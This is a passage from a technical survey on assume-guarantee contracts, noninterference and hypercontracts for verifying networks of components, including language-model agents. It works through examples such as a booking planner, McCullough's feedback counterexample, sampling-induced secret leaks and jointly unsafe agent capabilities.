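If the customer requires g ≥ 2 for every v ≥ 50, the engineers can keep the planner and calculate what a new perception module must guarantee. The system contract is C = (v ≥ 50, g ≥ 2) and the planner's contract is C₁ = (e ≤ 1, g ≥ 2). The quotient's assumption A ∩ G₁ is that v ≥ 50 and the planner satisfies its contract. Where this assumption holds, the quotient's guarantee requires both g ≥ 2 and e ≤ 1. If e ≤ 1, the planner's contract already ensures g ≥ 2, so the quotient excludes only the traces with v ≥ 50 and e > 1. The new module must therefore guarantee e ≤ 1 whenever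 v ≥ 50. The 0.5 m module does this, but the 1.5 m module and the one with the sliding bound do not.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, did the same for a learned object detector in a car approaching a crosswalk. Their system contract requires the car to behave correctly with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d) when a pedestrian is present, where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10. The controller's contract assumes that the detector recognises a fraction t of pedestrians, with t at least 0.6, and guarantees correct behaviour with probability at least 1.58t − 0.622. The quotient requires t to be at least 0.6 and at least 1.02 − 0.063d. The second bound is about 0.96 at d = 1 and 0.71 at d = 5.

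The developers of the detector can compare these figures with its results on a test set. Probabilistic contracts address the separate question of whether those results carry over to real roads. The system contract in this example is very weak. At d = 5 it requires correct behaviour with a probability of only 0.495, and at d = 10 it requires nothing. The example shows how to derive a requirement for a detector, but its numbers are not a standard for a safe car.

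### Components that rely on each other

In the car, perception does not rely on the planner. But the booking network has a loop, since L reads the client's replies and the client reads L's offers. Suppose component 1 guarantees G₁ if G₂ holds, and component 2 guarantees G₂ if G₁ holds. Concluding from this that both hold would be circular.

The saturated guarantees are G₁ ∪ ¬G₂ and G₂ ∪ ¬G₁. Their intersection contains the traces on which both G₁ and G₂ hold and those on which both fail. The composed assumption is G₁ ∪ G₂, so the environment would have to ensure that at least one of the two holds for some independent reason, and nothing in the network does so.

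Induction over time can supply the reason. Suppose the client is also a program, and the requirement is that all messages are well formed. The contracts could be:

- L's offer in round k is well formed if all replies up to round k − 1 were.
- The client's reply in round k is well formed if all offers up to round k were.

There are no replies before L's first offer, so that offer must be well formed. The first reply is then well formed too, which makes the second offer well formed, and so on for every round. The argument needs a delay somewhere in the loop, which L provides by using only earlier replies. If both contracts referred to the same instant, the argument would have no first step. For example, two wires that each copy the other could both carry 0 or both carry 1.

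It also matters that "all messages are well formed" is a safety property. If a run violates it, there is a first malformed message. All earlier messages were well formed, so the sender's assumption held and the sender broke its contract.

Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2024), in *Contract composition for dynamical control systems*, build the delay into the contracts by letting a component's assumptions about its input at time k depend on its own outputs up to time k − 1. In their example, a self-driving car travels beside a human driver on a two-lane highway. The car can reasonably assume that the human will not change lanes while the cars are level, but this assumption depends on where the self-driving car has positioned itself. A component is strictly causal if its output at time k does not depend on its input at time k. Algebraic loops, which are loops without any strictly causal component,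 cause problems.

A delay does not help with liveness. Suppose L guarantees that it will eventually make an offer if the client eventually states a preference, and the client guarantees that it will eventually state a preference if L eventually makes an offer. If L waits for a preference and the client waits for an offer, neither ever sends anything. Both still meet their contracts, because neither assumption ever comes true. The inductive argument fails because an offer could still arrive after any given moment, so there is no first violation.

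One remedy is to make one guarantee unconditional, for example by having L always open with an offer. Another is to set deadlines, which turn the guarantees into safety properties. For example, the client might have to state a preference by minute 4 unless L has already missed a deadline, and L might have to make an offer by minute 5 unless the client has already missed one. L cannot have missed its deadline by minute 4, so a client that only waits violates its contract, and checking the client alone will find the fault.

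### Finding assumptions by learning

People used to write assumptions by hand, which is hard work. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, review a method that learns them. It relies on a simple rule with two premises:

1. K₁ meets the requirement T in any environment that satisfies A.
2. K₂ satisfies A, with no assumption of its own.

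It follows that K₁ and K₂ together meet T. The rule is not circular because K₂ relies on no assumptions. It needs an assumption A that is strict enough for the first premise, loose enough for the second, and preferably much smaller than K₂. For a finite-state K₁ and a safety requirement, a weakest assumption always exists, and it accepts exactly the environments in which K₁ meets T.

An algorithm called L* searches for this weakest assumption by testing short sequences of events. For the planner L and the rule about free mornings, it might test whether L keeps the rule after receiving X = 1 on a day when P = 0. A simulation shows that L does not, so the assumption has to exclude this sequence. After enough tests, L* proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests whether L keeps the rule whenever the assumption holds. If it does, the checker tests whether R satisfies the assumption. If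 R fails, the method examines the sequence that violated the assumption. If that sequence makes L break the rule, the network has a fault. Otherwise, the assumption was too strict, and L* revises it. The search can stop before it reaches the weakest assumption, because it only has to determine whether the network keeps the rule with this particular R.

The method requires a finite-state model of each component. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu extend it to infinite-state programs by grouping states according to a finite list of conditions. There is no obvious list of this kind for a language model, so the method would apply to a simplified model of L, and someone would have to establish that model's accuracy separately.

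### Computing contracts with tools

The formulas for composition and quotient produce long expressions full of internal variables, as the worked example began to show. Pacti, an open-source Python package, shortens them. Each Pacti contract lists a component's inputs and outputs. Its assumption may use only the inputs, and its guarantee only the inputs and outputs. After composing two contracts, Pacti removes the variables that connect them. It can do this because the conclusions remain valid whenever a composed contract is replaced by a weaker one, or a quotient by a stricter one, which is the same freedom used above with the planner's broken promise.

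The first version of Pacti handled only linear inequalities such as e ≤ 2.5 − v/50. Pacti also rejects a loop if the assumptions depend on the inputs that form the loop, so it cannot handle the inductive argument for L and the client. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes how designers can use Pacti before they have detailed models of the parts, and *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses its composed contracts to diagnose faults.

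Sharf and colleagues do allow loops, if the network has no algebraic loop. Their contracts are linear inequalities over a moving window of recent inputs and outputs. To check that the component contracts imply the system contract, their algorithms solve linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. Sharf and colleagues prove that the answers are exact and that the computation grows in proportion to the number of components, whereas a whole-system search grows exponentially. But the contracts must be written as linear inequalities, which is natural for speeds and distances and much less so for text.

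Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended Pacti to contracts about behavior over time. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL in which assumptions and guarantees consist of conditions that hold at the start, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often. The earlier design on which they based their case study assumed that urgent traffic conditions are absent infinitely often and that warning conditions are absent infinitely often. But the two could alternate forever, so that the car never has a clear moment to move. Narter and colleagues instead assume that both are absent at the same time infinitely often.

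The case study is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor commands a speed, and the vehicle follows it to within 0.5 m/s. The environment signals an urgent condition when the nearest obstacle is at most 10 m away, a warning between 10 and 15 m, and a clear road beyond that. Pacti composed the contracts and derived an assumption that neither contains, namely that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the road counts as clear. This assumption is needed because, between 15 and 20 m, the supervisor may command less than 2 m/s, which the vehicle's contract does not accept in normal driving mode.

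Together, the thresholds and the new assumption rule out any distance between 15 and 20 m. A car approaching a parked truck at a few metres per second would pass through that range, so it probably makes sense to change one of the contracts. Composition is useful here because it reveals the mismatch before anyone builds the system.

The quotient also gave a usable limit for a replacement supervisor, which may command at most d − 1.5 m/s at a distance of d metres. This is because the system must keep the car slow enough that at least 1 m would remain after one second of travel, and the vehicle may exceed the commanded speed by 0.5 m/s. Pacti computed this quotient and the full composition in a median of 0.93 seconds.

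The tool's running time depends mainly on how many variables it has to remove. In tests with true-or-false variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. With linear arithmetic, removing eight took less than a second. The results are also approximate. On random problems, one of the tool's two removal procedures gave the exact answer in 35% of the non-trivial cases and the other in 79%, although no answer was wrong in the unsafe direction. If the tool fails to show that one contract refines another, the refinement may still hold. For the booking network, the engineers would have to reduce X and O to a few bits before they could use the tool.

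Another approach is to find an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that implies the requirement. This is difficult for a large system because every possible step of every component must preserve the condition. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) give each component a contract and look for a local invariant that only that component's steps must preserve. The local invariants joined by "and" form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

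Dardik and Kang applied this to two protocols for distributed databases. In Two Phase Commit, a manager asks several databases whether they can complete a transaction and tells them to commit only if all agree. The requirement is that no database commits while another aborts. The proof covers any number of databases, which a search through states normally cannot. The other is an industrial protocol used at MongoDB. Dardik and Kang say that no existing automatic method can find an invariant for it, and that their own method succeeded with some human help. Networks that start new agents while running would need proofs like these, but a language-model agent lacks the precise written rules that both protocols have.

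### How contracts go wrong

A contract can hold and still be worthless if its assumption is contradictory. Suppose the car's perception module assumes visibility of at least 50 m, and someone adds a night-vision module that assumes visibility below 30 m. No environment satisfies both assumptions. The saturated guarantee of a contract with an impossible assumption contains every trace, so any component implements the contract and a verifier will report success. Using the verifier to search for a trace that satisfies the composed assumption would reveal the problem. An assumption can also be consistent but unrealistic, such as a visibility of 50 km, so it is worth checking how often data recorded in actual use satisfy it.

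A guarantee can also be impossible to meet. The condition K ∩ A ⊆ G holds trivially for a component with no traces, so the algebra does not rule out a contract that no real component could implement. For example, a contract might require L's first offer to be one the client will accept, which L cannot know in advance. Oca, Hermo and Bolotov point out in *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* that some strategy can fulfil a contract written in LTL exactly when some strategy can fulfil the formula A → G. Software can check whether such a strategy exists, but the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

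Perhaps the most common fault is an assumption that nobody has shown to hold. Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues observe that control engineers often make assumptions about one another's parts without telling anyone. The researchers balanced a pendulum with two controllers on separate processors, one planning a path and the other following it. Their contracts included timing constraints that designers usually leave out. The system behaved as intended when the engineers respected the constraints derived from the contracts and failed when they did not. This is one small system, but a network of language-model agents has even more room for unstated assumptions because its messages are in plain language.

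In the booking network, R's guarantee that X = 1 only if P = 1 depends on the calendar being up to date. If the calendar's owner accepts an appointment by phone and doesn't enter it until the evening, the guarantee fails even though R works correctly. Assumptions about the client are less reliable, because the client never agreed to a contract. For each assumption, the engineers should be able to name either the component whose guarantee discharges it or the person who will check it while the system runs. For example, L's assumption that replies are well formed could become the guarantee of a small parser between the client and L that discards malformed replies.

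## Why secure components can form an insecure network

The contracts so far have used trace properties, which survive composition because connecting components never adds traces. Hyperproperties can fail when components are connected or replaced. A network might reveal S even though each of its components keeps S secret. Replacing a component that keeps S secret with a more specific version, one that does nothing the old one couldn't do, can also create a leak. A verifier has to test for both failures.

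### A random bit that someone else publishes

Earlier, L protected S by combining it with a fair coin flip that the client never saw. Now suppose the coin flip comes from another component, B, which draws a random bit K, publishes it, and also sends it privately to component A. B could be a random-number service that posts its draws so that auditors can check them. A reads S and publishes Z = S xor K, which is 1 if S and K differ and 0 otherwise.

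The requirement is that every value of S is compatible with everything an outsider can see. Each component meets it:

- An outsider who watches only A sees Z. If Z = 0, then S and K could both be 0 or both be 1. If Z = 1, then either S or K could be the one that is 1.
- An outsider who watches only B sees K. B never receives S, so K is compatible with both values of S.

The connected network has four traces of the form (S, K, Z):

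(0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0).

An outsider now sees both K and Z and can always compute the secret, because S = K xor Z. For example, K = 1 and Z = 0 occur together only when S = 1.

Stating the requirement in probabilities would not have prevented this. If K is a fair coin, Z is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever S is, so A also meets the requirement of equal probabilities. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a program adds a secret number to a random integer of any size and publishes the sum. Every sum is possible for every secret, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference. If a second program printed the random integer, anyone who saw both outputs could subtract to find the secret.

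The check of A went wrong because it left K out. If the engineers had to label K as public or secret before checking A, A would fail the check either way. If K is public, anyone who knows it can work out S from Z. If K is secret, A has to hide both S and K, but Z = 1 reveals that they are not both 0.

In contract terms, A keeps S secret on the assumption that no outsider sees K, and B violates that assumption. *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* (Shi, McDermid and Moffett, 1993) attached such conditions to noninterference, and contracts over hyperproperties develop the idea further.

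### McCullough's feedback loop

Private links are not the only reason secure components can form an insecure network. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether generalized noninterference still holds when components can exchange messages freely. In McCullough's best-known counterexample, two components each satisfy the property, but the network they form does not. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes the example in detail.

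In present-day terms, suppose two agents process confidential jobs and pass each job on when they finish it. A member of the public can send a "cancel" signal to agent 1, which forwards it to agent 2. If agent 1 has no unfinished job when it forwards the signal, it may either publicly report "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. Agent 2 follows the same reporting rule when the signal reaches it.

Each agent satisfies generalized noninterference. An agent that reports "nothing to cancel" could have had any number of secret jobs, since it may have just finished the last one. If it sends no report, it could still have had no jobs, since the report is optional.

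When the two agents are connected in a loop, agent 1 passes its finished jobs to agent 2, and agent 2 passes its own back to agent 1. A job that enters this loop never leaves it. If messages travel instantly, one of the agents is always holding the job, so they cannot both report "nothing to cancel". An outsider who sees both agents report "nothing to cancel" therefore knows that no secret job ever arrived.

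McLean also works out the probabilities, assuming that an agent with nothing to cancel says so half the time and that a circulating job is equally likely to be with either agent.

| Public reports | No secret job | A job is circulating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| Agent 1 only | 25% | 25% |
| Agent 2 only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program on the secret side could use this difference to send an outsider about a sixth of a bit each time. If each agent alone works so fast that it never has an unfinished job, its reports carry no information, so the leak comes from the loop.

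McLean attributes the failure to feedback. Generalized noninterference requires a run that combines the secret inputs of one run with the public events of another. In a one-way chain, such a run of the first component only has to produce messages that the second can accept. In a loop, the second component's replies also have to match what the first component received. For any number of steps, the two agents have a pair of runs that contain a secret job and both reports and that fit together for that long, but every such pair eventually mismatches.

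### Wirings that preserve secrecy

McLean compares several requirements under three kinds of wiring: components side by side with no exchange, one-way chains, and feedback. The first two preserve generalized noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) likewise proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. The xor network has no feedback, but it does not contradict these theorems, because A violates generalized noninterference once K counts as a secret input.

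Two other requirements hold for a network with feedback whenever they hold for each of its components. One is a stronger version of noninference than the formula given earlier. It requires that deleting all secret inputs and outputs from any run leaves a possible run. The other is separability, which requires that any secret activity can occur together with any public activity. Separability is often too strict, because it also forbids public events from affecting secret ones. For instance, it would prevent the booking network from keeping a confidential log of the client's replies.

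Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, designed a requirement that allows such a log, which they call the perfect security property. It has two parts:

1. Deleting all secret events from a run leaves a possible run.
2. Take a run and a point after which it contains only public events. If some secret event could happen at that point, the run with that event inserted must also be possible, with the same public events after it.

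If every component has this property, the network has it too, however the components are connected. When a secret event can happen at some point in the network, it can happen at that point in every component that takes part in it. Each of these components can then continue with the same public events as before. The network can also continue this way, because any sequence that every component can produce is by definition a run of the network. Zakinthinos and Lee argue that no weaker property stops all flow from secret to public, but they consider only which runs are possible, not how probable they are.

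*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed restrictiveness as a security policy because connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. According to *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002), Johnson and Thayer later found a weaker requirement, forward correctability, that is also preserved however systems are connected. Forward correctability adds a timing condition to generalized noninterference. If a secret input is inserted or deleted just before a public input, it must be possible to repair the run by changing only what happens after that public input.

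Forward correctability excludes agent 2. Suppose agent 2 receives the cancel signal and reports "nothing to cancel" in some run, and a secret job is then inserted just before the signal. Generalized noninterference lets agent 2 repair the run by finishing the job before the signal arrives. Forward correctability does not allow this repair, so agent 2 would have an unfinished job when the signal arrives and could not report "nothing to cancel".

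Mantel explains most of these results with a single lemma. He divides events into those that an outsider can see, those that are confidential, and the rest. A typical secrecy requirement is that if someone inserts or deletes confidential events in a run, they can make the run possible again by adjusting only the remaining events. When two components share messages, an adjustment in one may require a change in the other, so the lemma requires that they not rely on adjusting the same event. The xor network violates this condition because the private message carrying K is one of the remaining events for both A and B.

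What else the components need depends on how far the adjustments spread:

- If they never involve shared events, the components need nothing more.
- If adjustments in one component affect the other but not the reverse, the affected component must tolerate extra confidential events without changing what an outsider sees.
- If the effects go both ways, both components must tolerate extra confidential events, including some that arrive just before a public event.

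The lemma led Mantel to a requirement that is weaker than forward correctability but still holds however the components are connected. It also shows that a component that takes part in no public events, or in no confidential events, meets most of these requirements automatically, even if it is untrusted. Engineers can therefore save effort by having as few components as possible handle both kinds of event. In the safe booking network, only R needs access to S, so most of the work of protecting S goes into R.

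Generalized noninterference can also be enough in a network with loops if the returning message is delayed until after the next public event, or if every loop has at least three components. Mantel attributes both remedies to Zakinthinos and Lee. A language model that calls a tool and reads the answer forms a loop of two, so engineers would probably have to add the delay.

### When removing runs creates a leak

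Suppose a component reads a secret bit S and may output either bit, O. Its set of traces contains all four pairs (S, O), so every output is compatible with every value of S. A replacement that always outputs S has only the traces (0,0) and (1,1). The original could produce both, so the replacement is a refinement and satisfies every trace property the original did, but its output reveals the secret.

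McLean uses the same construction for systems that run over many steps. His original system can do anything, and the refinement repeats each secret input as a public output one step later. He uses this to show that removing possible outputs is enough to cause a leak. Refinement can also cause leaks by adding details that outsiders can observe, such as timing.

In the one-bit example, six of the nine possible refinements leak information about S. For each value of S, a refinement can keep the output 0, the output 1 or both, which gives nine versions, including the original. The secrecy requirement holds only in the three versions where both values of S keep the same outputs.

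Contracts can guarantee less about a replacement component when the requirement is generalized noninterference rather than a trace property. If the old component satisfies a trace property, any new component that refines it does too. Under generalized noninterference, however, a new component can reveal a secret even if the old one could have given every one of its answers.

Language models are especially prone to this problem because operators often change how a model picks its output. A model that samples from its full probability distribution can produce almost any answer, so nearly every combination of secret and answer is possible, and generalized noninterference holds almost automatically. But many settings remove unlikely answers, so the property may no longer hold.

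Suppose that on free mornings L offers the morning with probability 0.97 if S = 0 and 0.90 if S = 1. L can then offer either slot whatever the value of S, and if a client initially considers both values equally likely, an afternoon offer raises the probability of S = 1 only to about 0.77. The operator then turns on nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps only as many of the most likely answers as are needed for their total probability to reach the threshold. If S = 0, the morning's probability is already above 0.95, so L always offers the morning. If S = 1, it is only 0.90, so L can still offer either slot, and an afternoon offer now proves that S = 1.

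Always picking the most likely answer would remove the leak in this case, since L would offer the morning for both values of S. But if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the same setting would fully reveal S, while sampling would give only a weak hint. A fixed random seed, which developers use to make results repeatable, can also reveal S. If L hides S with a coin flip and the coin lands the same way every time, the offer changes exactly when S does.

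A new model version usually adds some runs and removes others. Either can cause a leak, so engineers need to repeat the secrecy check whenever the model or its sampling settings change.

### Requirements that survive both changes

A hyperproperty is downward-closed if it still holds whenever some of the system's runs are removed. Incer and colleagues note that basic noninterference is downward-closed. Any two runs that violate it in the smaller system were already possible in the larger one. The same argument works for every k-safety requirement and for every HyperLTL formula whose quantifiers are all "for every trace". It fails for generalized noninterference, which requires certain runs to exist, and for requirements that probabilities be equal, since removing runs changes the probabilities of those that remain.

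Any wiring without loops also preserves deterministic noninterference. Suppose each component's public outputs are a function of its public inputs alone, and no wire carries a secret output into a public input. Without loops, one can number the components so that each receives messages only from lower-numbered ones.

1. Component 1 gets all its public inputs from outside the network, so its public outputs are a function of the network's public inputs.
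2. Each later component gets its public inputs from outside or from the public outputs of earlier components. By the previous steps, all of these are functions of the network's public inputs.
3. Substituting these functions into the component's own function shows that its public outputs also depend only on the network's public inputs.

In the safe booking network, X = f(P) and O = g(X), so O = g(f(P)), and S does not appear.

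Substitution can fail in a loop without a delay. If O = g(X) and X = f(O), then O = g(f(O)), which may have several solutions, as with the two wires that copy each other. Which solution occurs could depend on a secret. With a delay, each message depends only on earlier ones, so the same proof works round by round. The order in which messages arrive must not depend on a secret either. If L reacts to whichever message comes first, and R takes longer on days with a sensitive appointment, the order can reveal S.

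However, a model that samples its answers fails the deterministic requirement unless its random draw counts as a public input. This seemed stricter than necessary in the earlier coin example, where L's hidden coin protected S. The strictness is useful in the xor network because A fails the check immediately, whether or not another component publishes K.

### Agents that are dangerous only together

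*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a failure that looks similar but concerns what agents can do. It models capabilities, such as "can read the calendar", as nodes in a directed hypergraph, a network of rules in which one rule can have several preconditions. A rule ({u₁, u₂}, {f}) means that anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ also gains f. Applying the rules to a set of capabilities until nothing new appears gives the set's closure, and the set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

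Spera's minimal example has three capabilities and the single rule above, with f forbidden. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂. Neither can apply the rule alone, so each is safe, but together they can reach f. In a booking assistant, u₁ could be reading the calendar, u₂ sending messages to clients, and f disclosing an appointment. This could not happen if every rule had only one precondition, because at least one of the agents could then reach alone any given capability that they reach together.

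Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades. The contribution is to apply it to AI agents and offer ways to check for it. A particular group of agents can be checked by pooling their capabilities and computing the closure. This takes little compute, because the time required is proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules, and k the largest number of preconditions in a rule.

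Some of the paper's other mathematical claims do not hold up:

- **Minimal unsafe sets.** Spera claims that it is coNP-complete, and so presumably intractable, to decide whether a given set is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. Yet one can decide this by computing the closure of the set and then the closure after each removal, which takes polynomial time. The claim could be true only if P = NP. Listing all such sets can be hard, because there may be a great many of them. With 20 prerequisites for f, and three interchangeable capabilities for each, there are 3²⁰ sets to list, or about 3.5 billion.
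- **Emergent capabilities.** Spera claims that deciding whether any capability emerges only through rules with several preconditions is P-complete, which would make it hard to speed up with parallel computers. The proof works for the question of whether one named capability emerges, but not for whether any does.
- **Diminishing returns.** Spera claims that a capability adds less to the closure the more capabilities are already present, and derives from this a guarantee for a simple method of choosing new ones. The minimal example is a counterexample. Adding u₂ to an empty set adds one capability, but adding it to {u₁} adds two.

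These errors do not affect the minimal example or the closure test. Spera also examined 900 records of agents using tools from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step with several joint preconditions. The same team labelled both sets, and replication on two other benchmarks was still pending. Such rules therefore seem common, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to anything forbidden.

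The record of a single run is enough to prove that the agents reached a forbidden capability, such as disclosing an appointment. Detecting the leak of S in the xor network requires comparing runs, because the leak consists in how Z varies with S when K stays the same. The two problems also differ in that removing a capability from a safe group always leaves it safe, but removing runs from a component can expose a secret.

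Spera concludes that checking components one at a time can give no formal guarantee about the system. This is true if each agent's check ignores what the others might supply, but the ordinary contracts of the previous section can include assumptions about that. Agent 1 avoids f on the assumption that nobody supplies u₂, and an engineer who compares this assumption with agent 2's capabilities will find the conflict. For secrecy, the assumptions themselves have to be hyperproperties, since "an outsider learns nothing about S from K" is a statement about many runs.

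In the table, "holds" means that if every component meets the requirement, the network does too. The last column shows whether a component still meets the requirement after losing some of its runs.

| Requirement | One-way wiring | Feedback | Removing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace property | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Deterministic noninterference | Holds | Holds if every loop has a delay | Holds |
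| Every S fits what an outsider sees, ignoring private links | Can fail, as in the xor network | Can fail | Can fail |
| Generalized noninterference | Holds | Can fail, as in McCullough's example | Can fail |
| Restrictiveness or forward correctability | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Separability, McLean's noninference or the perfect security property | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| No forbidden capability, with each agent checked alone | Can fail | Can fail | Holds, also when capabilities are removed |

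## Contracts over hyperproperties

In the xor network, component A kept S secret only as long as no outsider learned K. An ordinary contract cannot express this assumption because it is about many runs. A hypercontract can, because it describes environments and implementations by hyperproperties. The idea came from a project on the security of industrial systems such as cars and factories. In *Quantitative Contract-Based Synthesis and Verification for CPS Security*, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) wanted to let manufacturers combine suppliers' parts and still reason about security, which ordinary contracts did not allow. They developed the theory with Incer and Benveniste in *Hypercontracts*.

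### Components and compsets

The theory requires components to have an order, where K ≤ K′ means that K is a more specific version of K′, and a composition K ∥ K′ that respects this order. If components are sets of traces, as in the booking network, the order is ⊆ and composition is intersection. Components can also be, for example, state machines ordered by whether one can match every step of the other.

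Incer and colleagues call a set of components a compset. For components made of traces, a compset is simply a hyperproperty, and a component meets it by being a member. N, the set of networks whose offers do not depend on S, is a compset. To compose two compsets, one composes every member of the first with every member of the second. The quotient goes the other way:

H / H′ = {K : K ∥ K′ ∈ H for every K′ ∈ H′}.

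It contains the components that give a result in H whichever member of H′ they are connected to.

The theory can admit only some compsets, but those it admits must form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have a smallest admitted compset that contains both and a largest one that both contain. If the theory admits only compsets of the form 2^T, which contain all subsets of one trace set T, it reduces to ordinary trace properties, which cannot express N. Admitting all compsets makes it possible to express N but requires much more computation.

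### Environments and implementations

A hypercontract is a pair (𝓔, 𝓢) of compsets, written in script letters here to keep them apart from the secret bit S. 𝓔 contains the environments in which the component has to work. 𝓢 says what the closed system, meaning the component together with its environment, must satisfy. The implementations follow from these two as the quotient

𝓘 = 𝓢 / 𝓔.

For the planner L, let 𝓔 be the components in which X is a function of P, and let 𝓢 be N. The quotient can be worked out by hand:

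1. Suppose a component has two traces with the same P and the same X but different offers. Some environment in 𝓔 allows both traces, and the closed system then violates N. Such a component is not an implementation.
2. Suppose a component has no such pair, so that O is a function of P and X. In any environment from 𝓔, X is a function of P, so O is too. Such a component is an implementation.

𝓘 is therefore the set of components in which O is a function of P and X. S can influence the offer only through X, and the assumption about X rules out that influence. L meets this contract because it copies X. The leaking R is not an acceptable environment, since it sends different messages for the same P when S changes. Under these contracts, the fault is therefore in R, although L produces the revealing offer.

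Incer and colleagues call a hypercontract compatible if it has at least one environment and consistent if it has at least one implementation. These are weak checks for requirements such as N because, as with ordinary contracts, a component with no traces is enough to pass them.

A hypercontract is saturated when 𝓔 is as large as possible, that is, when 𝓔 = 𝓢 / 𝓘. Saturating L's contract would add only environments that themselves restrict the offer, and R cannot restrict it.

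Ordinary contracts are a special case. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) translates (A, G) into environments 2^A and a closed-system specification 2^(A ∩ G). The quotient is then 2^(G ∪ ¬A), which contains exactly the components that meet the saturated guarantee. *Hypercontracts* uses 2^G for the closed system and describes the result as saturated. Both translations give the same implementations. But if G is already saturated, these implementations meet 2^G in every environment, so the largest 𝓔 contains every component, not just the subsets of A. Using 2^(A ∩ G) avoids this slip.

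### Refinement, composition and quotient

The formulas are shortest if each hypercontract is written as its environments and implementations, C = (𝓔, 𝓘).

| Operation | Environments | Implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, C₁ ≤ C₂ | 𝓔₂ ⊆ 𝓔₁ | 𝓘₁ ⊆ 𝓘₂ |
| Composition, C₁ ∥ C₂ | (𝓔₁ / 𝓘₂) ∩ (𝓔₂ / 𝓘₁) | 𝓘₁ ∥ 𝓘₂ |
| Quotient, C / C₁ | 𝓔 ∥ 𝓘₁ | (𝓘 / 𝓘₁) ∩ (𝓔₁ / 𝓔) |

Refinement and composition follow the same principles as for ordinary contracts. In the composition formula, 𝓔₁ / 𝓘₂ contains the environments that C₁ can accept whichever implementation of C₂ is connected.

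The quotient formula is derived using the mirror of a hypercontract (𝓔, 𝓘), which is (𝓘, 𝓔), the contract as seen from the environment's side. Incer and colleagues prove that C / C₁ is the mirror of the composition of C₁ with the mirror of C. The missing component's surroundings are the existing part and the system's environment together, hence 𝓔 ∥ 𝓘₁. When connected to the existing part, the missing component must make the whole meet the system contract and give the existing part an environment that part can accept.

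These formulas are enough to verify one round of the booking network. R's hypercontract accepts any environment and requires X to be a function of P. Every implementation of R therefore satisfies L's assumption, whatever else is connected, because composition only removes traces. The composed contract needs no assumption. Its implementations have X = f(P) and O = g(P, X), so O is a function of P. N therefore holds for every R and L that meet their contracts.

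Merging combines several contracts for one component, and it has a weak and a strong form. Suppose L has the secrecy contract above and another that requires an answer within a minute if the client's replies are well formed. If R starts to leak, the secrecy contract's assumption fails. The strong form then releases L from both guarantees, while the weak form still requires it to meet the deadline. The weak form seems better for networks of AI components, where some assumption is likely to fail quite often.

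### Deriving a selector

The main example in *Hypercontracts* uses the quotient to design a missing component. A circuit reads public data P, a secret S and a bit U, which is 0 when the user has no right to see secret data. The system contract assumes that U = 0 and requires the output O to equal f(P) for some function f.

Two existing parts are meant to compute the same function f\*. Part 1 guarantees O₁ = f\*(P) when the secret S is zero, and part 2 guarantees O₂ = f\*(P) when S is not zero. Otherwise, each may output anything, including the secret. Neither contract restricts the environment, so their composition requires both guarantees.

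The quotient's implementations are the components K for which some f exists such that, on every trace of K, if both parts keep their guarantees and U = 0, then O = f(P). Incer and colleagues turn this into a usable design by making the contract stricter in three steps:

1. They drop the restriction to environments with U = 0, so the component must work for every user.
2. They choose f = f\*.
3. They require the component to output O₁ when S is zero and O₂ when it is not. Whichever part it selects is then the one that guarantees f\*(P).

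Each step refines the contract, so the result still solves the problem. The final contract does not mention f\*, and a supplier could build the selector without knowing what the two parts compute. The drawback is that the selector gives everyone the same output, while the original contract placed no limit on what a privileged user could see.

The leaking summary from the booking network can serve as part 1. Let f\*(P) = P, let O₁ be 1 when P = 1 and S = 0, and let O₂ be 1 when P = 1 and S = 1.

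| P | S | O₁ | O₂ | Selected O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When P = 1, both O₁ and O₂ reveal S. The selector also reads S, and its output would reveal S if its inputs were unrelated. None of the three components satisfies noninterference on its own, but the whole network does. This is the reverse of the xor example, in which secure components formed an insecure network. Testing each component separately for noninterference would reject this design.

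The design depends on outsiders not seeing O₁ or O₂, and on both parts computing the same function. If each part guaranteed only that its output is *some* function of P in its own case, part 1 could always offer the morning and part 2 always the afternoon, and the selected offer would reveal S. The two existing contracts therefore name f\*, which makes them ordinary trace properties, and only the system contract needs a hyperproperty. Two language models are unlikely to agree on every input, so a selector between them would probably leak information about S.

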